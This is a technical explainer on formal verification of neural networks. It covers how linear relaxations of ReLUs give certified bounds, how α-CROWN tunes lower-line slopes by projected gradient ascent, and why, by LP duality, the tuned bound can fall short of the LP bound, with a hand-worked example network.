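# Optimising the slopes of linear relaxations in neural network verification, and why the result can fall short of the best bound

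## How linear relaxations give a certified bound

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region. It is needed for safety-critical uses such as aircraft collision avoidance, and for image classifiers, which can change their answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to see. Testing alone cannot provide this proof because there are too many possible inputs. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so allowing each pixel just two values gives 2^784 images to try, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) note in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*.

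Most current verifiers avoid enumeration by enclosing each nonlinear operation of the network between straight lines and combining the lines. This gives a certified bound, a number that provably lies below (or above) the network's output for every input in the region. Some of the lines have an adjustable slope, which a method called α-CROWN tunes. According to LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in the two most recent editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

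### The verification problem

The verifier receives a network f with a single output number and a region C of allowed inputs, and has to prove that

f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C.

The region is usually a box, with an interval for each input, or a norm ball, which contains every point within a distance ε of some centre x0. Although f has a single output, the method also works for classifiers. To show that a classifier keeps the label "7" throughout C, one lets f be the score for 7 minus the score for another digit, and repeats the proof for each of the other digits. The subtraction is linear, so it becomes part of the last layer. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) put questions from control engineering into the same form. In one of their cases, f is the amount by which an energy-like function of the system's state falls in one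 time step. If f is positive everywhere in the region except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is stable.

The obvious approach is to compute the true minimum, the smallest output the network takes on C, and check its sign, but this can be slow for networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), so it passes a positive value through unchanged (the neuron is on) and turns a negative value into 0 (the neuron is off). Once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network is one linear function, which is routine to minimise. But a solver that tries the combinations of states one by one faces up to 2^n of them for n ReLUs, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observe in *Reluplex*. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which they tested their solver have 300 ReLUs each. Their solver needs far fewer than 2^300 cases in practice, but it can still take hours on a network of this size.

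Katz and colleagues also gave a proof that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in that proof and shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that the problem remains hard for such networks on every input region that contains an open set, so the difficulty does not come from awkward input regions.

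Even approximating the minimum of f is hard in the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor, and minimising f is the same as maximising −f. The paper also covers networks with few inputs. A network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs has on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. Checking them all is essentially the best possible algorithm under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, but it is infeasible when d = 784.

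So verifiers mostly compute something weaker, a certified lower bound on f over C. The bound must be sound, meaning that it never exceeds the true minimum of f over C, though it may be loose. A bound of 0 or more proves the property, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the property may be false or the bound may be too loose.

### Enclosing a ReLU between straight lines

A ReLU neuron takes a value z and outputs y. Suppose the verifier already has pre-activation bounds l and u for this neuron, so that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in C. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and y = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, meaning it acts as a linear function and does not loosen the bound. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the kink at z = 0 lies between l and u.

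A linear relaxation replaces the kinked curve of an unstable neuron by linear constraints that enclose it. The tightest convex enclosure of a single neuron is the triangle relaxation:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper constraint is the chord from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), and the other two follow the ReLU's two linear pieces. This relaxation is usually credited to Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), which added a linear approximation of the whole network to the encoding that an exact solver works on. A linear-programming solver can also minimise f subject to the triangles of all unstable neurons together, which gives the bound that later sections call the LP bound. Such solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*,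 methods that propagate bounds can be a few orders of magnitude faster.

The fast methods give up one side of the triangle. They keep the chord on top and put a single line underneath:

αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The number α is the slope parameter, and every value between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. When z is negative, αz is at most 0, which is the ReLU's output. When z is positive, αz is at most z, which is the output in that case. The choice of α within this range therefore affects the tightness of the final bound but not its soundness.

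Singh and colleagues explain that a valid and useful constraint is discarded because keeping it would produce too many combinations. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds up p unstable ReLU outputs with positive weights. With two lower constraints per output, there are 2^p ways to combine them into a lower bound on the sum, and the number keeps growing from layer to layer. With one lower and one upper constraint per output, the lower bound is a single linear function at every stage.

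### Backward bound propagation

Backward bound propagation combines the lines into a bound on f. It starts at the output, which is exactly a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant, and works towards the input one layer at a time.

Consider one term of the sum, w·y, where y is the output of an unstable neuron and w its coefficient. The verifier needs an expression that is linear in z and never larger than w·y. The sign of w settles which line to use. If w ≥ 0, a smaller y makes the term smaller, so the lower line applies:

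w·y ≥ wα·z.

If w < 0, a larger y makes the term smaller, and the upper line applies:

w·y ≥ w·u/(u − l)·z − w·u·l/(u − l).

The last term is a constant, which the verifier adds to a running total. It is negative because w and l are negative and u is positive. A stable neuron needs no choice of slope, since its coefficient carries over unchanged if the neuron is on and becomes 0 if it is off.

After this step the bound is a linear function of the values z entering the layer. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, so the verifier substitutes that sum, which is a matrix multiplication, and adds the biases to the running total. This substitution is exact. Then comes the next layer of ReLUs, with new coefficients and new signs. At the input the process ends with a vector a and a number c such that

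f(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in C.

The coefficient w in the rule is the accumulated product of everything between this neuron and the output. It depends on the slopes already in use nearer the output, so changing α in a late layer can flip the sign of a coefficient in an early layer and switch the line used there. In networks with skip connections, a value reaches the output by several paths, and the verifier has to add up the contributions from all of them before it relaxes the neuron. LeCates and Wu schedule their backward pass to process each node only after all the nodes that depend on it.

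What remains is to minimise a·x + c over the region, and this has a closed form. Over a box, each input goes to the lower end of its interval where its coefficient is positive and to the upper end where it is negative. Over a norm ball, the tool is Hölder's inequality, which states that |a·(x − x0)| ≤ ‖a‖_q · ‖x − x0‖_p when 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some point of the ball reaches equality, so the minimum is exactly

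a·x0 − ε‖a‖_q + c.

The most common ball lets every input move by at most ε (p = ∞). In that case ‖a‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the formula agrees with the one for a box. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) stated the whole procedure in this generality in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* and called it CROWN. Their version gives the upper and lower lines separate slopes and covers other activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid.

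The same steps, with the two lines exchanged, give an upper bound on f. The lower line then applies wherever the coefficient is negative, so the slope α affects this bound too.

Every step either rewrites an expression exactly or replaces it with one that is no larger for any x in C, so the final number cannot exceed the true minimum and the bound is sound. However, current tools compute in floating-point arithmetic, and for most of them, including LeCates and Wu's, the guarantee holds only up to rounding error.

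### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

The steps above require l and u for every unstable neuron, and the verifier computes them by the same procedure. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes treating the value entering a neuron as the output of a shorter network and running backward bound propagation from there, once for the lower limit and once for the upper. The values entering the first layer's neurons are linear in the input, so their limits are exact. The second layer's limits use relaxations of the first layer, the third layer's use relaxations of the first two, and so on up to the output.

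These extra passes account for most of the computation. A single backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. With m layers of n neurons each, bounding all the neurons takes on the order of m²n³ operations, by Zhang and colleagues' count, because every layer needs its own passes through all the layers before it. In 2018, this took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

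Interval arithmetic takes less computation than backward propagation, but it pushes ranges forward through the network and ignores how they depend on each other. A small network in a paper by Singh and colleagues shows how this loosens the bound. Two inputs x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], one ReLU receives x1 + x2 and another receives x1 − x2, and the next neuron adds the two outputs. Each ReLU receives a value in [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic bounds the sum by 2 + 2 = 4. Backward propagation bounds each ReLU from above by the chord z/2 + 1, where z is the ReLU's input. When the two chords are added, x2 cancels and leaves x1 + 2, so the bound is 3, compared with a true maximum of 2.

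In practice, tools combine the two methods. LeCates and Wu's program first runs interval arithmetic to find which neurons are stable, then runs backward passes only where they can improve the limits. These passes are worthwhile because tighter limits bring the chord closer to the ReLU. At z = 0 the chord lies −ul/(u − l) above the ReLU, which is 0.5 for limits of −1 and 1 but 1 for limits of −2 and 2. Loose limits in an early layer therefore widen the relaxations of later layers, and they can also make a neuron look unstable when it is always on or always off.

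### Choosing the slope by area

The slopes still need values. CROWN and DeepPoly, the system of Singh and colleagues, choose them neuron by neuron with a rule about area. The region between the ReLU and the line αz, over the interval from l to u, has area

αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2.

This expression is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. The area between the lower line and the chord is u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for slope 1. The rule therefore picks slope 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 if it extends further below.

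CROWN and DeepPoly choose different slopes only when u = −l, in which case every slope encloses the same area. There, CROWN uses a slope of 1 and DeepPoly uses 0. LeCates and Wu treat the two analyses as equivalent, which is correct for nearly all neurons in a trained network.

With the area rule, Zhang and colleagues could certify larger input changes than with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that made the lower line parallel to the chord. The gain was 19 to 21 per cent on MNIST networks with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and 26 per cent on seven-layer networks for the image set CIFAR-10, at about twice the running time.

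Choosing the line with the smaller area is still only a rule of thumb. The final bound depends on how far the lines are from the ReLUs at the input that minimises a·x + c, and on each neuron's coefficient in the sum. The area takes account of neither, so the line with the smaller area can easily be the worse one at that input.

### A small network to compute by hand

The following function comes from no benchmark, but it is small enough for every number to be checkable on paper, and it serves as the example from here on:

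f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − x − 1/2) − ReLU(x)/2 + x + 0.6, for x in [−1, 1].

It has two unstable neurons, an inner one that receives x and an outer one that receives ReLU(x) − x − 1/2. Their slopes are α1 and α2, respectively. The terms x and ReLU(x) also reach the output directly. A strictly layered network can carry them there with stable neurons, such as ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1 and ReLU(ReLU(x) + 1) = ReLU(x) + 1. Stable neurons need no relaxation, so the computation below is the same for both networks.

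Finding the true minimum requires checking three cases. For x ≥ 0, the outer neuron is off and f(x) = x/2 + 0.6, which is at least 0.6. For x between −1/2 and 0, both neurons are off and f(x) = x + 0.6, which falls to 0.1 at x = −1/2. For x between −1 and −1/2, the outer neuron is on and outputs −x − 1/2, which cancels the x term and leaves f(x) = 0.1. The true minimum is therefore 0.1, so the property f(x) ≥ 0 holds.

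Let α1 = 1 and α2 = 0. The inner neuron has limits −1 and 1, so its lower line is x and its upper line is (x + 1)/2. To find the outer neuron's limits, we treat ReLU(x) − x − 1/2 as an output. The coefficient of ReLU(x) is +1, so the lower limit uses the lower line, which gives x − x − 1/2 = −1/2. The upper limit uses the upper line, which gives (x + 1)/2 − x − 1/2 = −x/2, whose maximum is 1/2. Both limits are exact in this case.

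The backward pass for f starts at the outer neuron. Its coefficient is +1, so its lower line applies, and with α2 = 0 that line is 0. This leaves

f(x) ≥ −ReLU(x)/2 + x + 0.6.

The inner neuron now has the coefficient −1/2. That is negative, so the upper line applies:

f(x) ≥ −(x + 1)/4 + x + 0.6 = 0.75x + 0.35.

On [−1, 1] the right-hand side is smallest at x = −1, which gives a certified bound of 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.4. The slope α1 did not affect this last pass, because the pass did not use the inner neuron's lower line.

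At x = −1 the network outputs 0.1, which is 0.5 above the bound. The whole gap comes from the outer ReLU, whose output of 1/2 the relaxation replaces with 0. The inner neuron's upper line is exact at that input.

The area rule does no better on this network. DeepPoly's tie-break sets α1 = 0, which loosens the outer neuron's lower limit to −3/2, so the rule selects α2 = 0 without a tie. The backward pass is then the same as above and gives −0.4. CROWN's tie-break gives α1 = α2 = 1. The outer neuron then contributes ReLU(x) − x − 1/2 in full, and the sum simplifies to ReLU(x)/2 + 0.1. The inner neuron's lower line turns this into x/2 + 0.1, whose minimum is again −0.4. This time the looseness comes from the inner neuron, whose lower line equals −1 at x = −1, where the ReLU outputs 0. With any of these three settings, a verifier has to report the property as unproved, although it holds by a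 margin of 0.1.

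## Tuning the slopes by gradient ascent

The area rule fixes each slope once, before the backward pass begins. α-CROWN instead treats the slopes as variables and searches for values that raise the certified bound.

### The objective

Let α stand for the list of slopes of all the unstable neurons. For any choice of α, backward propagation ends with a linear function a·x + c whose coefficients depend on α. Minimising it over the region gives the certified bound

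F(α) = min over x in C of [a(α)·x + c(α)].

The verifier maximises F(α) with every slope between 0 and 1. The inner minimum over x has a closed form, so only the search over α remains. For an upper bound on f, the verifier takes the maximum over x and minimises it over α. Xu and colleagues print "min" over α in their formula for the lower bound, but they mean "max", as in LeCates and Wu's version.

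A single neuron shows how tuning the slope can improve the bound. The function ReLU(x) − x/2 on [−1, 1] equals |x|/2, so its true minimum is 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with its lower line αx gives (α − 1/2)x, which has the minimum −|α − 1/2|. The area rule can only pick slope 0 or 1, and both give a bound of −0.5, while a slope of 1/2 gives the exact minimum of 0.

### The gradient

Gradient ascent requires the derivative of F with respect to each slope. In practice, software computes it by automatic differentiation, which records the arithmetic of the backward pass and applies the chain rule to it. When the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, the derivative also has a simple form that can be derived by hand.

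Let x* be the input at which a·x + c takes its minimum, and let w be the coefficient of a neuron when the backward pass reaches it. If w is negative, the pass uses the chord, so the slope has no effect and the derivative is 0. If w is positive, the pass replaces the neuron's output with αz and then substitutes the lines of the earlier layers into z. Let ẑ be the value of that substituted expression at x*. Then

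∂F/∂α = w·ẑ.

Changing a slope can also move x*, but this adds nothing to the derivative. Over a box, for instance, x* stays at the same corner until one of the coefficients in a changes sign.

So a steeper line raises the bound if ẑ is positive, and a flatter line raises it if ẑ is negative. In the first hidden layer, ẑ is the true value entering the neuron at x*. In deeper layers, it is an estimate built from the earlier lines. The formula includes the neuron's coefficient and its position at the minimising input, both of which the area rule leaves out.

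### The algorithm

The procedure for a lower bound runs as follows.

1. Compute the pre-activation bounds, find the unstable neurons and set their slopes by CROWN's area rule.
2. Run the backward pass with the current slopes and minimise the resulting linear function, which gives F(α).
3. If this is the highest value so far, store it. If it is 0 or more, stop, because the property is proved.
4. Differentiate F with respect to every slope.
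5. Add to each slope its derivative times a step size η.
6. Set any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. This is the projection that gives projected gradient ascent its name.
7. Go back to step 2, unless the iteration limit has been reached.

In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) apply this procedure to a network that decodes images sent by radio. They describe DeepPoly as the procedure with zero iterations. The tuned bound is never worse than CROWN's, because the first pass uses CROWN's slopes and the verifier keeps the best value.

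Keeping the best value matters because a step can overshoot. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) − x/2, the derivative of the bound with respect to α is 1 below α = 1/2 and −1 above it. With a step size of 0.3 and a starting slope of 0, the slope goes to 0.3, then 0.6, then back to 0.3, and keeps alternating between these two values. The bound alternates between −0.2 and −0.1, so a verifier that returned the last value could end up with the worse one. The leading verifiers use the Python library auto_LiRPA for α-CROWN, and its documentation page *Bound Options* lists saving the best iteration as the default. Shrinking the step size over time also helps, and LeCates and Wu do this after every iteration.

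### Why every step is sound

The line αz lies on or below the ReLU for every α between 0 and 1, so F(α) is a valid lower bound at every iteration. The highest of these bounds is also valid. Running out of time, choosing a bad step size or even using a wrong gradient can therefore make the bound looser, but not incorrect.

Soundness depends on only one part of the search, the projection. A line with a slope of 1.1 would not be a lower bound, because it would reach 1.1 at z = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1. Nor would a line with a slope of −0.1, because it would reach 0.1 at z = −1, where the ReLU outputs 0.

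Li and colleagues state the guarantee for general computation graphs. It requires only a valid linear relaxation at each operation, so the method extends to other activations once someone has worked out their valid slopes. Le and colleagues did so for the PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned number a, where the ReLU multiplies them by 0. They prove that for a ≤ 1, any line through the origin with a slope between a and 1 is a valid lower bound.

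A proof checker therefore does not have to trust the optimiser. TorchLean, a library for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, uses this. According to TorchLean's *α-CROWN configuration*, Lean stores the slopes, and a separate optimiser may tune them before Lean replays the certificate. So the rule in TorchLean's *α-CROWN transfer step (graph dialect)* covers only the propagation for given slopes, not the optimisation loop.

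### A successful run on the example network

The example network from the previous section has a true minimum of 0.1, but CROWN and DeepPoly both certify a lower bound of only −0.4. Suppose the search starts from DeepPoly's slopes, α1 = α2 = 0, with a step size of 0.5.

In the first pass, the minimising input is x = −1. The inner neuron has coefficient −1/2, so the pass uses its upper line (x + 1)/2, which is 0 at x = −1. The estimated value entering the outer neuron is therefore 0 + 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The outer neuron has coefficient +1, so this value is also the derivative for α2. The derivative for α1 is 0 because the pass does not use the inner neuron's lower line. The step adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to α2 and leaves α1 unchanged.

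| Pass | α1 | α2 | Certified bound | Derivative for α1 | Derivative for α2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.275 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.025 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | – | – |

The inner neuron's coefficient is α2 − 1/2. By the fourth pass it is positive, so the pass now uses the inner neuron's lower line, and α1 has a derivative of −0.25. The step would take α1 to −0.125, but the projection sets it back to 0. The fifth pass gives a bound of 0.1, which proves the property after four steps.

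The bound now equals the true minimum, so it cannot be improved further. With α2 = 1, the sum simplifies to ReLU(x)/2 + 0.1, as it did with CROWN's slopes, but the inner neuron's lower line is now 0, so the bound is 0.1.

The same procedure never reaches a positive bound when it starts from α1 = α2 = 1, the slopes that CROWN's tie-break selects.

### Where the bound has kinks

F changes continuously with the slopes, but it is not smooth. When a neuron's coefficient passes through 0, the backward pass switches between the chord and the lower line. The bound does not jump, because both lines are multiplied by a coefficient of 0 at the switch, but its derivative can still jump there.

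On the example network, the bound is

F = −0.4 + α2/2 when α2 ≤ 1/2, and

F = −0.4 + α2/2 − α1(α2 − 1/2) when α2 ≥ 1/2.

At α2 = 1/2, the derivative with respect to α2 changes from 1/2 to 1/2 − α1. In the run above, α1 was 0, so the derivative stayed at 1/2 and the search passed this point without slowing. With α1 = 0.4, the derivative would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and α2 would move at a fifth of its earlier speed.

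Kinks also arise when an entry of the vector a changes sign, because the minimising input then moves to a different corner of the box. This happens for ReLU(x) − x/2, where the bound −|α − 1/2| peaks at the kink. Gradient ascent with a constant step size tends to jump back and forth across such a peak.

Over a box and with fixed pre-activation bounds, F is linear in each slope separately between kinks. It is generally not linear in all the slopes together, because slopes from different layers multiply each other, as α1 and α2 do in the formula above.

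### From FROWN to α-CROWN

The search over slopes is older than α-CROWN. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) introduced FROWN in *Fastened CROWN*. The method starts from a restriction in CROWN that they call self-consistency, which means that CROWN uses the same lines for the earlier layers when it computes the limits of different neurons.

They prove that, under this restriction and with one lower and one upper line per neuron, CROWN's formula already gives the optimum of the linear program built from those lines. Running a linear-programming solver on the same lines would therefore not improve the bound. A better bound requires different lines or more lines per neuron.

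FROWN drops the restriction, which is allowed because each neuron's limits have their own proof, and two proofs can use different valid lines for the same ReLU. For example, suppose x ranges over [−1, 1], one neuron in the second layer receives ReLU(x), and another receives ReLU(x) − x. Both values have a true minimum of 0. With lower slope α, the certified lower limits are −α for the first value and −(1 − α) for the second. Using slope 0 for the first and slope 1 for the second makes both limits exact, which no shared slope can do.

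Lyu and colleagues maximise each neuron's lower limit, or minimise its upper limit, over the slopes and intercepts of all earlier lines. Solving this problem directly is impractical because each line must satisfy a constraint at every point between l and u, so they reduce each line to at most one free variable with a known range. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line remains the chord and the lower slope ranges over [0, 1], which leaves the same variables as in α-CROWN. They then optimise these variables by projected gradient descent, although the problem is generally non-convex for networks with more than two layers.

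FROWN certified larger regions than CROWN in nearly all of Lyu and colleagues' tests, but tuning the lines for each neuron separately takes time. FROWN took about 45 seconds per image on one processor for a seven-layer ReLU network with 100 neurons per layer, when every input could move by at most ε. The alternative, which used a linear-programming solver, had not finished after 10,000 seconds. For networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, Lyu and colleagues saved time by tuning the neurons of a layer in groups.

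Xu and colleagues called their version of the search "optimized LiRPA", and it later became known as α-CROWN. LiRPA, short for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, is their term for methods such as CROWN. They maximise only the bound on the network's output, whereas FROWN gives each neuron its own objective. Gradient ascent can still tune the slopes used to compute the pre-activation bounds, because the output bound depends on them.

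Tuned bounds can be used inside branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each case separately. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 networks, an existing solver based on linear programming took an average of 522 seconds on the easiest set of properties. Untuned bounds took 587 seconds, even with many cases processed at once on a graphics processor. Tuned bounds took 94 seconds with one case at a time and 12 seconds with many at once. Parallel hardware therefore gave no advantage over the existing solver until the bounds were tight enough. The gain was smaller on the hardest set for the same network, where the average fell from 2,875 to 634 seconds.

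### Settings in current tools

The number of gradient steps depends on how often the verifier repeats the search. Xu and colleagues took 100 steps for the initial bound, which they computed once per property. They took at most 10 for each case in branch and bound, and stopped earlier if the bound became positive or no longer improved.

Similar numbers are still in use. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) compared their method with the verifier α,β-CROWN, using 100 iterations for α-CROWN and 20 for β-CROWN, the extension that handles case splits. LeCates and Wu used 20 iterations and an initial step size of 0.5.

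If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, each iteration needs only one backward pass from the output and the differentiation of that pass. Updating the pre-activation bounds as well takes much more computation, because every iteration then repeats the backward passes for all the hidden layers. Le and colleagues write the algorithm this way, but by default auto_LiRPA tunes only the bounds of the last layer.

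Another design choice is which bounds may share slopes. LeCates and Wu tune the lower and upper output bounds in two separate runs, each with its own slopes. This takes more time, but a slope that tightens the lower bound often loosens the upper one. Within a run, they maximise the sum of the lower bounds over all outputs. If each output has its own slopes, this also maximises each bound. If the outputs share slopes, the slopes have to be a compromise between them.

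Memory limits this separation when a tool also tunes the pre-activation bounds. Consider a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, all of them unstable. Each neuron in the second layer needs its own 1,000 slopes for the first layer, and each neuron in the third needs 2,000 for the first two. That makes three million slopes for the lower limits and another three million for the upper limits. auto_LiRPA has an option, off by default, that makes all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes, which would reduce the total from six million to 6,000. The documentation recommends it for very large models but warns of slightly looser bounds.

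### Luna, an implementation in C++

LeCates and Wu wrote their program, Luna, because α-CROWN was previously available only in Python, which is awkward to call from verifiers written in other languages. Luna uses the C++ version of the Torch library, so it also computes its gradients by automatic differentiation. It creates a slope only when a backward pass first reaches an unstable neuron.

The comparison of Luna with the Python library auto_LiRPA used 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from the 2025 VNN-COMP competition, with the same number of iterations and the same step size for both. On ordinary processors with a limit of 300 seconds, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 instances and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Luna's output intervals were narrower on average for five sets, equally wide for four and slightly wider for two. The largest difference was about 10 per cent, on a set of networks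 that approximate controllers.

Luna may have had more slopes to tune, and the programming language may have little to do with these differences in width. Luna tunes the slopes behind the pre-activation bounds together with the others, while auto_LiRPA's documented default leaves those bounds fixed. LeCates and Wu kept each tool's default settings apart from the iteration count and the step size.

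On a graphics processor, Luna and the Python library both finished every instance, and Luna was between 1.5 and 3.8 times as fast, depending on the benchmark set. Much of the difference appears to be fixed start-up time. On ten of the eleven sets, the Python library took about 5 to 9 seconds longer per instance, whether the networks were small or large. In a separate test on ordinary processors with two tiny networks, where the analysis itself takes almost no time, Luna needed 0.53 seconds and the Python library about 4.8. A verifier that loads the library once and then bounds thousands of cases would incur this start-up time only once. On the eleventh set, which contains image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna averaged 13 seconds and the Python library 25, a gap that start-up time alone probably doesn't explain.

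## What the best slopes can achieve when the pre-activation bounds are fixed

If the pre-activation bounds l and u are fixed, no choice of slopes can raise the certified bound above the LP bound, which is the optimum of the linear program with a triangle relaxation at every unstable neuron. The best slopes attain the LP bound if l and u satisfy a condition that most verifiers meet without checking. Both facts follow from linear programming duality.

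### Slopes as multipliers

The linear program treats the output y of each unstable neuron as a variable. It minimises f, which is a linear function of these variables, subject to x in C and to the triangle constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ s(z − l), where s = u/(u − l).

Each z is a weighted sum of earlier outputs plus a bias, so it needs no variable of its own.

Every linear program has a dual problem, which is to find the best lower bound that one can prove by adding up multiples of the constraints. Let μ, γ and λ be the multipliers of a neuron's three constraints, in the order above. All of them must be at least 0. The Lagrangian is

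L = f − Σ [μy + γ(y − z) + λ(s(z − l) − y)],

with one bracket for each unstable neuron. Wherever the constraints hold, every bracket is at least 0, so L ≤ f. If one now drops the triangle constraints and minimises L over x in C and over all values of y, the result is therefore at most the LP bound. This fact is called weak duality.

Without its constraints, y can run off to infinity in either direction, so the minimum is finite only if the total coefficient of each y is 0. Let w be the coefficient that y receives from f and from the later layers. The requirement is

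w = μ + γ − λ,

and the neuron then contributes

(γ − λs)z + λsl

to the earlier layers.

This is backward bound propagation in another notation. If w ≥ 0, let λ = 0, γ = αw and μ = (1 − α)w. The contribution is then wα·z, the same as the lower line gives. The slope α = γ/(μ + γ) is thus the share of w placed on the constraint y ≥ z, and the rest is placed on y ≥ 0. If w < 0, let μ = γ = 0 and λ = −w. The contribution is then ws(z − l), the same as the chord gives.

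A backward pass with any slopes between 0 and 1 therefore produces valid multipliers, and by weak duality its bound cannot exceed the LP bound.

Wong and Kolter used the dual in this way in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018). They started from the linear program but computed valid multipliers in one backward pass instead of running a solver. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues showed that several methods differ only in the slope they use in this pass. Fast-Lin uses a slope of u/(u − l), and CROWN chooses the slope by area.

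The example network shows what such a proof looks like. Write y1 and y2 for the outputs of its inner and outer neurons, so that f = y2 − y1/2 + x + 0.6. The successful run in the previous section ended with α1 = 0 and α2 = 1. The outer neuron has w = 1, and its slope of 1 puts all of this on the constraint y2 ≥ y1 − x − 1/2. Substituting the constraint gives

f ≥ y1/2 + 0.1.

The inner neuron now has w = 1/2, and because its slope is 0, all of w is applied to the bound y1 ≥ 0, which gives f ≥ 0.1. The LP bound is therefore at least 0.1, and it cannot be higher because the true minimum is 0.1. Since the relaxation is exact on this network, CROWN and DeepPoly certify only −0.4 solely because of the slopes they use.

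### When the best slopes attain the LP bound

Strong duality holds for any linear program with a finite optimum, so the best multipliers give exactly the LP bound. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that, with l and u fixed, the optimal slopes, together with the optimal split multipliers if there are case splits, also give exactly the LP bound (Corollary 3.2.1 of their paper). In the proof, they take the optimal multipliers of the linear program, set α = γ/(μ + γ) at each unstable neuron and run the backward pass with these slopes.

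The appendix's conversion formulas assume, without giving a reason, that λ and μ + γ are not both positive at any neuron. They need this restriction because a backward pass uses either the lower line or the chord at each neuron, so it cannot reproduce multipliers where both are positive. The natural reason would be complementary slackness, the rule that a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality at the optimum of the linear program. The chord and the lower constraints meet only at two corners of the triangle, at z = l and z = u. If every unstable neuron lies strictly between these limits at the optimum, the optimal multipliers satisfy the restriction. At a corner, both λ and μ + γ may have to be positive.

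A calculation that is not in the paper shows that this can matter. Take −ReLU(z) with l = −1 and u = 0.5, and suppose the relaxations of the earlier layers guarantee only −1 ≤ z ≤ 1. The tighter upper bound of 0.5 might come from an exact solver.

The chord is (z + 1)/3. The ReLU has the coefficient −1, so the backward pass uses the chord, and the choice of slope has no effect. The resulting expression is −(z + 1)/3, which falls to −2/3 at z = 1. In the linear program, however, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ (z + 1)/3 imply z ≤ 0.5, so y is at most 0.5 and the LP bound is −0.5.

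The dual reaches −0.5 with μ = 0, γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5. These values satisfy γ − λ = −1, as the coefficient requires. The remaining multiple of z is 0.5 − 1.5/3 = 0, and the constant is 1.5 × (1/3) × (−1) = −0.5. Both γ and λ are positive, so no slope can represent this solution, and even the best slopes give only −2/3.

The triangle itself implies l ≤ z ≤ u, but the pass does not enforce these limits. It uses them to construct the neuron's chord, then replaces the neuron with a line and minimises over whatever the earlier layers allow.

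Salman and colleagues write the dual in a form that keeps these limits. At each neuron, the proof can pass part of the coefficient of z back to the earlier layers and minimise the rest directly over the interval from l to u. The backward pass always sends the whole coefficient back, which they call greedy and, for unstable neurons, suboptimal. In the example, sending nothing back means minimising −(z + 1)/3 over [−1, 0.5], which gives −0.5.

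The corollary therefore also requires that the triangles of the earlier layers imply l ≤ z ≤ u for every unstable neuron. This condition is sufficient, and the proof works back from the output. For given values of z in the last hidden layer, the minimum of the linear program is attained on the chord for each neuron with w < 0 and at max(0, z) for each neuron with w ≥ 0. Since max(0, z) is the largest value of αz for α between 0 and 1, the LP bound is a minimum over the earlier layers of a maximum over slopes. The expression is linear in the slopes for fixed z and linear in z for fixed slopes, so a standard minimax theorem allows the slopes to be chosen first. This leaves a linear program of the same kind with one layer fewer, and the same argument applies to each layer back to the input. Each step drops the limits l ≤ z ≤ u of one layer, which doesn't change the bound if the earlier triangles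 imply them.

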